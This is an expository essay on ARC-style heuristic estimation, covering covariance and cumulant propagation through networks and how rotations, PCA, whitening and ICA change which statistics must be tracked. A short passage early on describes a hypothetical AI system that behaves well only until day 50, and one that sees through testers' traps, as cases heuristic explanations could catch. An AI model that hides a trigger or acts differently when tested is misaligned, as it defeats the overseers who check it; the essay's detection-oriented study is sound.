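# Choosing the basis for tracked covariances in neural networks: neurons, rotations and learned features

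## What does it mean to track covariances inside a network?

Each layer of a neural network takes a vector, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The output is the layer's activation, which the next layer takes as input. If the network's input is random, so are the activations. Each entry then has a mean and a variance, and each pair of entries has a covariance. A heuristic argument estimates the network's average output by computing a chosen set of these statistics layer by layer and assuming that the rest are zero. Which statistics it needs to track, and how many, depends on the coordinates used to write the activations.

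The method comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to predict an AI system's behaviour from its weights without waiting for it to appear.

### Estimating an average without running the network

The usual test case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain kind of network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write it as

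$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(1)}x\big)\cdots\big).$$

Here each $W$ is an $n \times n$ weight matrix, $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and $\phi$ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately and is usually the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The quantity to estimate is $\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(X)]$, where the entries of $X$ are independent standard normal variables. The average is over inputs only, since the weights are those of one particular network, and the estimator can use them.

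A network's average output can be useful to know. For example, if we add a last stage that returns 1 when the network's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability of catastrophe.

The obvious method is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running random inputs through the network and averaging the results. A typical error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and each run takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. The great strength of sampling is that it requires no understanding of the network, but it does badly on rare events. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows that the three are independent can estimate each one separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply to get $10^{-18}$.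 Sampling the conjunction directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs. ARC also worried, when it announced a public contest on the MLP problem, that a highly intelligent system may not fall for the situations testers construct to tempt it, however many they try.

The alternative is to deduce the average from the weights. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call such estimates deductive and sampling inductive, though they admit that they cannot define the difference formally. The difference is not randomness, since a sampler that picks its inputs by a fixed pseudorandom rule is deterministic but provides no more explanation than a random one. In an example from ARC, a network takes strings of $n$ bits, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. Suppose the network is then run on a hundred inputs and returns 1 every time. Sampling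 would give an estimate of about 1, but a deductive estimator should give $100/2^n$, because the runs show the output for only a hundred of the $2^n$ inputs and provide no structural reason why the others should resemble them.

That answer is a terrible practical guess, as ARC acknowledges. But ARC holds that if the network really does return 1 everywhere, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its estimate only when it is given that explanation.

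### The presumption of independence

What should a deductive estimator assume about relations that nobody has explained to it? Christiano and colleagues propose a default. If one has estimates of $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ and knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, one takes

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

This is the presumption of independence, which mathematicians have long used informally. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$, so one guesses that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime with probability roughly $1/\ln^2 N$, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. The guess is defeasible, meaning that a newly noticed relation between the two events can change or overturn it. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, but there it fails because one of the two must be even. For twin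 primes, the known relations raise the estimate by about 30 percent, and nobody has found one that overturns it.

A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a number $X$, together with a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, and returns a best guess $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m)$. A *heuristic argument* is one of those $\pi_i$, written in whatever formal language the estimator accepts. The estimator is like a program that checks proofs, except that it returns a number even when it is given no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no result until it has a valid proof.

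Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, though in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimator should be linear, like an expectation. It should respect proofs, so if one can prove $X \geq 0$, some argument should force the estimate to be non-negative whatever other arguments are in the set. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. Finally, by the presumption of independence, the estimator should treat any $X$ and $Y$ as independent if no argument has connected them.

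They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Take $A + B + C$, where each term is $+1$ or $-1$ and the default guess for each is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate from 0 to 1. If $B$ and $C$ both happen to be $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the valid argument has increased the error from 1 to 2. We should expect this to happen occasionally when we add correlations to an estimate one at a time.

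In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu explained informally why someone would want such arguments for an AI system. The goal is an argument that makes it obvious why the system behaves as it does. Filan raised the case of a system that plans to behave well only until day 50, and Xu treated it as a system that internally checks whether the date is before day 50. Any adequate explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that this check always came out true. That explanation stops applying on day 50, and someone can notice this without knowing what the system is about to do.

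### Covariances and cumulants

Correlations arise inside a network because different parts of it reuse the same inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logic circuit with three random input bits. If we assume that each gate's inputs are independent, we calculate that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 30/64. The true probability is 16/64, and the two differ because two AND gates share an input.

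Covariance measures exactly the error that the presumption makes for a pair of variables:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance. For three or more variables the right generalisation is the joint cumulant, written $\kappa$. It isolates the part of a joint relation that smaller groups of the variables cannot account for. The definition goes through the partition formula, which expresses the mean of a product as a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into groups, with one cumulant for each group. Two variables can stand apart or together:

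$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y) + \kappa(X,Y).$$

So $\kappa(X)$ is the mean and $\kappa(X,Y)$ the covariance. Three variables allow five divisions:

$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X,Y)\kappa(Z) + \kappa(X,Z)\kappa(Y) + \kappa(Y,Z)\kappa(X) + \kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

Every term except the last is built from means and covariances, so the formula defines $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$ as what remains. The order of a cumulant is the number of variables in the bracket, counting repeats. A cross-cumulant is a cumulant that involves at least two different variables.

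The expectation of a product of three variables can come entirely from their third-order cumulant. For example, let $X$ and $Y$ be independent standard normal variables and let $Z = XY$. All three means are zero, and so is every covariance between two different variables, so an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ based only on means and covariances would be 0. The true value is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = 1$, all of which comes from the third-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$.

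Cumulants are convenient for this work because all cross-cumulants are zero for independent variables, and all cumulants of order three or more are zero for jointly Gaussian variables. Means and covariances therefore describe jointly Gaussian variables completely. Christiano and colleagues extend the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables by presuming that the joint cumulant is zero unless there is a reason to think otherwise. They call this better than nothing, but say they do not think it is the right guess in general.

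### Three estimates for one circuit

Their demonstration uses arithmetic circuits, in which every node is an input, a constant, a sum of two earlier nodes or a product of two earlier nodes. Take independent standard normal inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let

$$b = 1 + z_2, \qquad a = z_1 + z_2, \qquad c = ab.$$

The output is $c$, and multiplying out shows that its true mean is $\mathbb{E}[z_2^2] = 1$.

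*Mean propagation* keeps one number per node, an estimate of its mean. It adds the means for a sum, which is always correct, and multiplies them for a product, which is the presumption of independence. Here $a$ has mean 0 and $b$ has mean 1, so the estimate for $c$ is $0 \times 1 = 0$. This estimate does not account for the dependence between $a$ and $b$, which both contain $z_2$.

*Covariance propagation* also carries a variance for each node and a covariance for each pair. Write $\mu$ for means and $\sigma$ for covariances. Sums remain exact: the covariance of $z_1 + z_2$ with any node is the covariance of $z_1$ with that node plus the covariance of $z_2$ with it. For a product the mean is now exact too, given its ingredients:

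$$\mu_c = \mu_a\mu_b + \sigma_{ab}.$$

Since $\sigma_{ab} = \mathrm{Cov}(z_1 + z_2,\, 1 + z_2) = \mathrm{Var}(z_2) = 1$, the estimate is $0 + 1 = 1$, which is correct.

The guesswork has moved one step further along, to the covariance between a product and some other node $x$. By the three-variable partition formula,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(ab, x) = \sigma_{ax}\mu_b + \sigma_{bx}\mu_a + \kappa(a,b,x),$$

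and covariance propagation drops the last term. That amounts to treating $a$, $b$ and $x$ as jointly Gaussian. The same assumption gives the variance of the product:

$$\sigma_{cc} = \sigma_{ab}^2 + 2\sigma_{ab}\mu_a\mu_b + \sigma_{aa}\sigma_{bb} + \sigma_{aa}\mu_b^2 + \sigma_{bb}\mu_a^2 = 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5.$$

This is also correct, because $a$ and $b$ are jointly Gaussian. Their product $c$ is not Gaussian, which leads to an error after two more gates. Let $d = c \times c$ and $e = d \times c$, so that $e = c^3$. Covariance propagation correctly gives $d$ a mean of $1 + 5 = 6$. It then estimates the covariance of $d$ with $c$ as $2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10$, and so the mean of $e$ as $6 \times 1 + 10 = 16$. The true mean of $e$ is 42. The missing 26 is the third-order cumulant $\kappa(c,c,c)$. Recovering it requires tracking third-order cumulants as well, which is what *cumulant propagation*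 does.

In *sparse covariance propagation*, the argument $\pi$ is a list of pairs of nodes. The estimator follows the rules above but computes covariances only for the listed pairs and treats all others as 0. Given several lists, it uses their union.

In the example, the original six nodes make 21 pairs, counting each node with itself. Tracking $(z_2, z_2)$, $(b, z_2)$ and $(a, b)$ is enough to get the mean of $c$ right. The first pair has covariance 1 by assumption, the second gets its value from the first, and the third from the second. Dropping any of the three keeps the 1 from reaching the product gate, so the estimate falls back to 0. Tracking all 21 pairs is the same as ordinary covariance propagation.

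Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow networks, and found that it often gave much more reasonable estimates than propagating means alone. They also note that it is easy to construct circuits on which it does worse than no estimate at all. Tracking only a sparse list of covariances and setting the rest to zero can introduce another error, a negative estimate for a variance.

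An MLP fits the same scheme. Multiplying by a weight matrix computes many weighted sums, so means and covariances pass through it exactly. The activation function introduces the approximation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls the general pattern deduction–projection. A deduction step carries out one piece of the computation exactly, and a projection step then simplifies the result before it becomes too complex. Setting untracked cumulants to zero is a projection. Wu and colleagues have developed a refined form of cumulant propagation that is more efficient than sampling for wide MLPs with random weights.

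### What makes an argument cheap

Computing a complete table of statistics is rarely practical. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants, and about 183 million fourth-order ones. A full table of order $k$ for a layer of width $n$ has on the order of $n^k$ entries, and pushing it through a weight matrix directly takes on the order of $n^{k+1}$ operations. An argument therefore requires little computation if it lists few entries, those entries are of low order, and the estimator can update them in few operations. For a circuit with $n$ gates, full covariance propagation takes time proportional to $n^2$, while the sparse version takes time proportional to $n$ plus the length of the list. At high orders, using the sparse version can reduce the time from exponential to polynomial.

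The length of an explanation affects its quality as well as the compute it needs. For example, you can prove that a circuit outputs 1 on every input by checking all $2^n$ inputs. Christiano and colleagues consider this a valid explanation but a bad one, because each of the $2^n$ checks succeeds for no evident reason, so the list of checks is as surprising as the fact it was meant to explain. As a rough measure of quality they suggest $\log \widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, \pi) - |\pi|$, the log of the probability that the estimator assigns to the fact $\varphi$ given the argument $\pi$, minus the argument's length. They regard the exact form as unreasonable, since length is only a proxy for how surprising an argument is. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a more general measure, which adds the information needed to state an explanation to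 the improbability of whatever it leaves unexplained.

An argument that takes little compute is not guaranteed to exist. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work for a network with one very wide hidden layer and arbitrary output weights, because the largest cumulants in such a network may not be the low-order ones. For trained networks, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order terms to track. This advice would be a list like $\pi$ that contains larger groups as well as pairs.

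### Neurons, rotations and learned features

To list the pairs whose covariances we track, we first have to choose which quantities to pair. A circuit's nodes are given, but in a network we have to choose them, and the obvious candidates are the neurons. A neuron is a single entry of the activation vector, and the activation function acts on each entry separately. The neuron basis is the coordinate system with one axis per neuron. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on reverse-engineering networks, compares a network to a compiled computer program, with the weights corresponding to the program's binary code and the activations to its memory. The essay lists "Neuron / Feature Direction" as the counterpart of a variable, which leaves open which of the two to use.

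A rotation replaces the neuron axes with other perpendicular axes by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$ (which also allows reflections). It preserves lengths, angles and the number of axes, and it can be reversed, so no information is lost. But the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $Q\Sigma Q^\top$, and its individual entries can change a great deal. The covariance between two axes may be large before the rotation and zero after it, or the reverse.

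A learned feature is a direction in activation space that a researcher finds by training a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, on the network's activations. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary, and each feature's coefficient measures how strongly it is present in that input. The dictionary typically holds more features than the space has dimensions, so the features overlap and are not strictly a basis. They are appealing for heuristic arguments because they may correspond to separate facts about the input. If those facts vary more or less independently, most covariances between features would be close to zero, and the list of covariances to track could be short.

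The small circuit shows why the choice of coordinates matters. In the coordinates $a$ and $b$, we had to track a covariance. The coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, so they have no covariance between them, and the variance of $z_2$ is enough. But the output, which is a single product in terms of $a$ and $b$, becomes $z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2 + z_2^2$ in terms of $z_1$ and $z_2$. Changing coordinates therefore simplifies the correlations but complicates the nonlinear step. This trade-off does not arise in sparse covariance propagation as Christiano and colleagues define it, because its lists refer to the nodes the circuit already has. For a network, somebody has to decide what the nodes are, and by what standard, before anyone can say which pairs matter.

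## What changes when the same activations are written in rotated coordinates?

Since a rotation loses no information, any difference it makes to a heuristic argument must come from the entries that the argument leaves out.

### The transformation law

Let $x$ be an activation vector, $A$ any matrix, and $y = Ax$, so that $y_i = \sum_a A_{ia}x_a$. Covariance is linear in each of its two arguments, so the sums come outside:

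$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j) = \sum_{a,b} A_{ia}A_{jb}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_a, x_b).$$

In matrix form, $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. Higher cumulants behave the same way. In the three-variable partition formula each variable occurs exactly once in every term. Expectations and covariances are linear in each variable, so $\kappa(X,Y,Z)$, which is whatever remains, must be linear in each variable too. Repeating this order by order gives

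$$\kappa(y_{i_1}, \dots, y_{i_k}) = \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_k} A_{i_1a_1}\cdots A_{i_ka_k}\;\kappa(x_{a_1}, \dots, x_{a_k}),$$

with one copy of the matrix for each index. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, call this law well known. It holds for weight matrices as well as rotations. Adding a constant vector, such as a layer's biases, shifts the means and changes nothing else.

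After a rotation, each fourth-order cumulant is a weighted sum of up to $n^4$ of the original ones. A table of cumulants that is almost all zeros can therefore become one with no zeros, or the reverse.

If $A$ is a rotation $Q$, its columns are perpendicular unit vectors, which means that $\sum_i Q_{ia}Q_{ib}$ is 1 when $a = b$ and 0 otherwise. When we add up the squares of all the new covariances, the factors of $Q$ cancel in pairs and leave

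$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)^2 = \sum_{a,b}\mathrm{Cov}(x_a,x_b)^2.$$

The same cancellation works at every order if we count each ordering of the indices separately. So a rotation preserves the total squared size of the cumulants at each order and never mixes orders. At order two it also preserves the covariance matrix's eigenvalues and its trace, which is the total variance. A rotation can change which entries are zero, and it can move squared size between the diagonal entries, which involve a single coordinate, and the cross-cumulants.

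Rotating the coordinates does not affect an estimator that keeps the full covariance matrix. The variance of a weighted sum $a^\top x$ is $a^\top\Sigma a$ in the original coordinates and $(Qa)^\top(Q\Sigma Q^\top)(Qa)$ in the rotated ones, and these are equal. The basis does matter to an estimator that drops entries of the matrix, because dropping entries and then rotating does not give the same result as rotating and then dropping them. Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two axes that each have variance 1, with covariance 0.9 between them. An estimator that tracks only variances is exact in the neuron basis, but in the rotated basis it assigns variance 1 to every direction, which is ten times too much for the second neuron. If the neurons instead have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the same rotation makes this estimator exact, because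 it produces uncorrelated axes with variances 1.9 and 0.1.

### Fifty million covariances in one direction

Now take a layer of 10,000 neurons, each with variance 1, in which every pair has covariance 0.01. This would happen if one shared influence accounted for 1 percent of each neuron's variance and everything else were private to that neuron. No single pair looks worth tracking. But suppose a unit in the next layer receives the sum of all the neurons divided by 100. If the neurons were independent, this sum would have variance $10{,}000/100^2 = 1$. Its real variance is

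$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big(10{,}000 + 10{,}000 \times 9{,}999 \times 0.01\Big) = 1 + 99.99 = 100.99.$$

Presuming independence gives an answer about 100 times too small. Accounting for a few pairs doesn't fix this, because each of the 49,995,000 distinct pairs contributes only 0.000002 to the answer. Even including half of them would give about 51, when the correct answer is about 101.

Let $w$ be the unit vector whose entries are all $1/100$. The covariance matrix is then

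$$\Sigma = 0.99\,I + 100\,ww^\top.$$

If we rotate the coordinates so that one axis lies along $w$, all the covariances vanish. The axis along $w$ has variance 100.99, and each of the other 9,999 has variance 0.99. Rotation preserves both the total variance, 10,000, and the sum of the covariance matrix's squared entries, 19,999. In the neuron basis, however, 9,999 of that sum comes from covariances that we would ignore if we assumed sparsity. In the rotated basis, one direction and two variances describe the entire matrix, at least until we apply the activation function, which acts on the neurons and not on the new axes.

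This direction is easy to write down only because its entries are all equal. Assuming independence also works well for most weight vectors in this layer. The average variance over all unit directions is 1, the total variance divided by the number of axes. A random unit vector typically has a squared overlap with $w$ of around $1/10{,}000$, which gives a variance of $0.99 + 0.01 = 1$. So the 50 million small covariances matter only if the next layer's weights line up with $w$, and we cannot tell whether they do from the size of the covariances.

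### Uncorrelated axes that are still dependent

Setting all the covariances to zero does not always make the coordinates independent. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two independent sources, each of which is zero 95 percent of the time. The rest of the time a source takes one of the values $\pm\sqrt{20}$, with equal probability, so its variance is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. Rotate by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

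Both have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. An estimator that tracked every mean and covariance would treat them as independent and predict $\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2] = 1$. But $uv = (s_1^2 - s_2^2)/2$, and each source has fourth moment $0.05 \times 400 = 20$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_1^4] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s_2^2] + \mathbb{E}[s_2^4]}{4} = \frac{20 - 2 + 20}{4} = 9.5.$$

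When either $u$ or $v$ is active, the other nearly always is too. With probability 0.095 exactly one source is nonzero, and then $u^2$ and $v^2$ both equal 10. One of $u$ and $v$ is active without the other only when both sources are nonzero, which has probability 0.0025. The covariance is zero because the sign of $u$ provides no information about the sign of $v$, but the size of one is a very good guide to the size of the other.

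The missing quantity is a fourth-order cross-cumulant. The means are zero, so the partition formula for four variables reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2] = \kappa(u,u)\,\kappa(v,v) + 2\,\kappa(u,v)^2 + \kappa(u,u,v,v),$$

and therefore $\kappa(u,u,v,v) = 9.5 - 1 - 0 = 8.5$.

The transformation law gives the same number. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the excess kurtosis of a symmetric three-valued variable, which is its fourth cumulant divided by its squared variance, as $(1-6p)/(2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of each nonzero value. With $p = 0.025$ this is 17, so each unit-variance source has fourth cumulant 17. The two sources are independent, so their cross-cumulants are zero. Each entry of the rotation is $\pm1/\sqrt2$, and the product of the four entries multiplying each source's cumulant is $1/4$, so $\kappa(u,u,v,v) = (17 + 17)/4 = 8.5$.

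In source coordinates, the fourth-order table has two nonzero entries, both 17, so its total squared size is $2 \times 17^2 = 578$. In the rotated coordinates, it has eight nonzero entries, all 8.5. Two are on the diagonal, and the other six are at the different orderings of $(u,u,v,v)$. The total squared size is unchanged, since $8 \times 8.5^2 = 578$.

The gap widens quickly with dimension. For 256 such sources, the source coordinates have 256 nonzero fourth-order cumulants. After a typical rotation, practically all of the 183 million distinct cumulants are nonzero, but their root-mean-square size is only about 0.004. Skipping every entry below 0.01 in magnitude would discard most of the entries and most of the total squared size.

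### Negative variances

In both of these examples every cross-cumulant of some order was dropped. Keeping some and dropping others can do something worse than give an inaccurate estimate, as Christiano and colleagues show with three variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of $X$ with $Y$ and of $Y$ with $Z$ are both 0.9, and nobody has computed $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. Then

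$$\mathrm{Var}(X - 2Y + Z) = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = -1.2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

If the estimator replaces the unknown covariance with 0, it computes a variance of $-1.2$, which is impossible. Two variables this strongly correlated with $Y$ cannot be uncorrelated with each other. Given the other entries, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ must lie between 0.62 and 1.

A better default comes from the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out distribution that has the known means and covariances. It sets

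$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = 0.81.$$

This follows from writing $X = 0.9Y + e_1$ and $Z = 0.9Y + e_2$, where the remainders $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have variance 0.19 and are uncorrelated with $Y$. If we presume that the remainders are independent of each other, the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The combination $X + Z - 2Y$ becomes $-0.2Y + e_1 + e_2$, with variance $0.04 + 0.38 = 0.42$. We are still presuming independence, but now between the parts of $X$ and $Z$ that $Y$ does not account for. Christiano and colleagues think this is quite likely the right guess here.

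The error grows with longer chains. If five variables have neighbouring covariances of 0.9 and the other covariances are treated as zero, the estimated variance of the alternating sum $y_1 - y_2 + y_3 - y_4 + y_5$ is $-2.2$. Filling in the missing covariances with the maximum-entropy guess, $0.9^k$ for variables $k$ steps apart, gives about $+1$. Christiano and colleagues object to replacing negative estimates with 0, because this amounts to assuming that the uncomputed terms exactly cancel the computed ones.

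Rotating to the eigenbasis, whose axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, avoids the problem. Every true covariance is zero in this basis, so there are none to keep or drop. The variance of any combination with coefficients $b_i$ is $\sum_i b_i^2\lambda_i$, where the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the axes and cannot be negative. But finding the eigenvectors requires the whole matrix, including the entry we wanted to avoid computing. Changing $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ from 0.81 to 0.62 changes the eigenvalues from about 2.74, 0.19 and 0.07 to 2.62, 0.38 and 0, and slightly changes the directions of two of the three eigenvectors.

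Negative variances are a tolerable problem for covariances, since they arise only when we try to be faster than full covariance propagation. When the pairs with known covariances form a chain or a tree, the maximum-entropy estimate takes linear time, though Christiano and colleagues do not know whether that method generalises.

At higher orders the problem can appear with a single variable, where there is nothing to rotate. Suppose $X$ has mean 0, variance 1, fourth cumulant 100 and third and fifth cumulants 0, and the estimator presumes that the sixth is 0 as well. These cumulants imply $\mathbb{E}[X^4] = 103$ and $\mathbb{E}[X^6] = 15 + 1500 = 1515$, so

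$$\mathbb{E}\big[(100X - X^3)^2\big] = 10{,}000 - 200 \times 103 + 1515 = -9085.$$

Christiano and colleagues give $-8485$ because they used 100 for the fourth moment. For the numbers to be consistent, the sixth cumulant would have to be at least 9,094. Strongly non-Gaussian variables like this one have large cumulants at many orders, so changing the axes cannot by itself make it safe to ignore cumulants above the fourth order.

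### Principal components and whitening

Finding the eigenbasis and using its axes as coordinates is called principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal direction is the unit direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. For the 10,000 neurons, the first principal direction is $w$.

Real networks rarely have a single dominant direction. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, computed the eigenvalues of activation covariance matrices in a deep image network trained to reconstruct its input. The $k$-th largest eigenvalue fell off roughly as a power of $k$. The exponent was slightly below $-1$ in the early layers, above $-1$ (slower decay) in the middle layers, and at or below $-1$ in the final layers, though the later layers departed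 visibly from a power law. In a language model, the exponent stayed above $-1$ throughout. With an exponent of exactly $-1$ and 1,000 dimensions, the first 10 principal directions hold 39 percent of the variance and the first 100 hold 69 percent. PCA would still remove every covariance in such a layer, but one could not describe a small set of directions in place of the whole basis.

PCA can also impose independence only up to second order, which is why its directions are perpendicular, as Comon (1994) pointed out in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. When two eigenvalues are equal, PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes for them. For example, the covariance matrix of the sparse sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ is the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector, and PCA cannot distinguish the source axes from $u$ and $v$.

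Whitening puts any set of activations into this position on purpose. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $x$, and write its covariance matrix as $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, with the eigenvectors in the columns of $U$ and the eigenvalues, all positive, on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. The whitened vector is

$$x_w = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(x - \mu).$$

Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the data to the principal axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates back. It is not itself a rotation, because it stretches some directions and shrinks others. The whitened data have covariance matrix $I$, and applying any rotation $R$ leaves it unchanged, since $RIR^\top = I$. So an estimator that keeps only means and covariances cannot distinguish one rotation of whitened data from another. Any differences between the rotated versions are in their cumulants of order three and above.

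### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses those higher cumulants to choose the rotation. Comon defined it as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components. The usual model behind it is $x = As$, where the entries of $s$ are independent sources and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix that mixes them. We may as well give each source variance 1, since $A$ can absorb the scale. Whitening then turns the model into $x_w = \tilde A s$ with

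$$I = \mathrm{Cov}(x_w) = \tilde A\,\mathrm{Cov}(s)\,\tilde A^\top = \tilde A\tilde A^\top,$$

so $\tilde A$ is a rotation, and only the rotation is left to find.

One way to find it is to look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. A sum of many independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a mixture should look more Gaussian than its sources. The fourth cumulant makes this precise. All the cross-cumulants of independent sources are zero, so for a unit vector $w$ the transformation law reduces to

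$$\kappa_4(w^\top s) = \sum_j w_j^4\,\kappa_4(s_j),$$

where $\kappa_4$ is the fourth cumulant of a single variable. Since $\sum_j w_j^2 = 1$, the sum of the fourth powers is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when $w$ lies along a single source. Forré proves that the absolute value of $\kappa_4(w^\top s)$ is largest exactly at the source axes whose own fourth cumulant is largest in absolute value, provided that at least one is nonzero. For the two sparse sources, a direction at angle $\theta$ from the first has fourth cumulant $17(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$. This is 17 along either source and falls to 8.5 at 45 degrees. A program that turns the axes until the value peaks will therefore recover the sources from the mixture alone.

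This search suits a heuristic argument. A rotation preserves the total squared size of the fourth-order cumulants, so the rotation that puts the most on the diagonal also leaves the least in the cross-cumulants that the argument would have to track or drop.

*Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) presents Comon's theorem: if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine the rotation up to the order and signs of the axes. This holds whether we require the components to be independent in pairs or all mutually independent. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs doesn't change which cumulants are zero.

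The proof depends on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the 1950s. The theorem, as described in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), is that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. So if a rotation of independent sources produces independent outputs, each non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one output, and its column in the rotation matrix has a single nonzero entry. If all but one of the sources are non-Gaussian, their columns lie along all but one of the axes. The last column is perpendicular to the others, so it must lie along the remaining axis. The rotation can therefore only reorder the sources and change their signs.

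The argument breaks down with two or more Gaussian sources. If $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables, then $Qz$ has the same distribution for every rotation $Q$, so no amount of data could show which axes produced it. This is a serious problem for recovering the original signals, such as separate voices from a recording, but not for a heuristic argument. Whitened Gaussian variables have no cross-cumulants in any rotation, so every choice of axes among them gives an equally short heuristic argument.

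A non-Gaussian source can still have a fourth cumulant of zero. By Forré's formula, this happens for a three-valued source when $p = 1/6$, that is, when the source is active a third of the time. If we rotate two such sources by 45 degrees, $\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2]$ is exactly 1, as independence predicts, and all fourth-order cross-cumulants are zero. The dependence appears at order six, where $\mathbb{E}[u^4v^2]$ is 1.5 instead of the 3 that independence predicts. Comon's theorem still applies to these sources, but an algorithm that uses only fourth-order cumulants cannot recover them. Ribot and colleagues explain that, in general, one can recover the rotation from cumulants of a single order only if at most one source has a zero cumulant of that order.

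### When no rotation gives independence

All of this assumes that independent sources exist. Some rotation always removes the covariances between coordinates, but there may be no rotation that removes all the cross-cumulants of order three or more. Ribot and colleagues prove that any symmetric table of order three or more is the cumulant table of some distribution, and a rotation has far too few adjustable angles to make all the cross-cumulants of a general table zero.

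A shared random scale can leave two uncorrelated coordinates dependent after every rotation. Let $s_1 = \sigma\varepsilon_1$ and $s_2 = \sigma\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal variables and $\sigma$, independent of both, is 0 half the time and $\sqrt2$ the other half. Thus $\sigma$ switches both coordinates on or off together. Each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is 0, but $\mathbb{E}[s_1^2s_2^2] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^4] = 2$, so their fourth-order cross-cumulant is 1. The joint distribution is rotationally symmetric, so the cross-cumulant is still 1 after any rotation. Removing it would require introducing $\sigma$ as a separate variable, which no linear change of coordinates can do.

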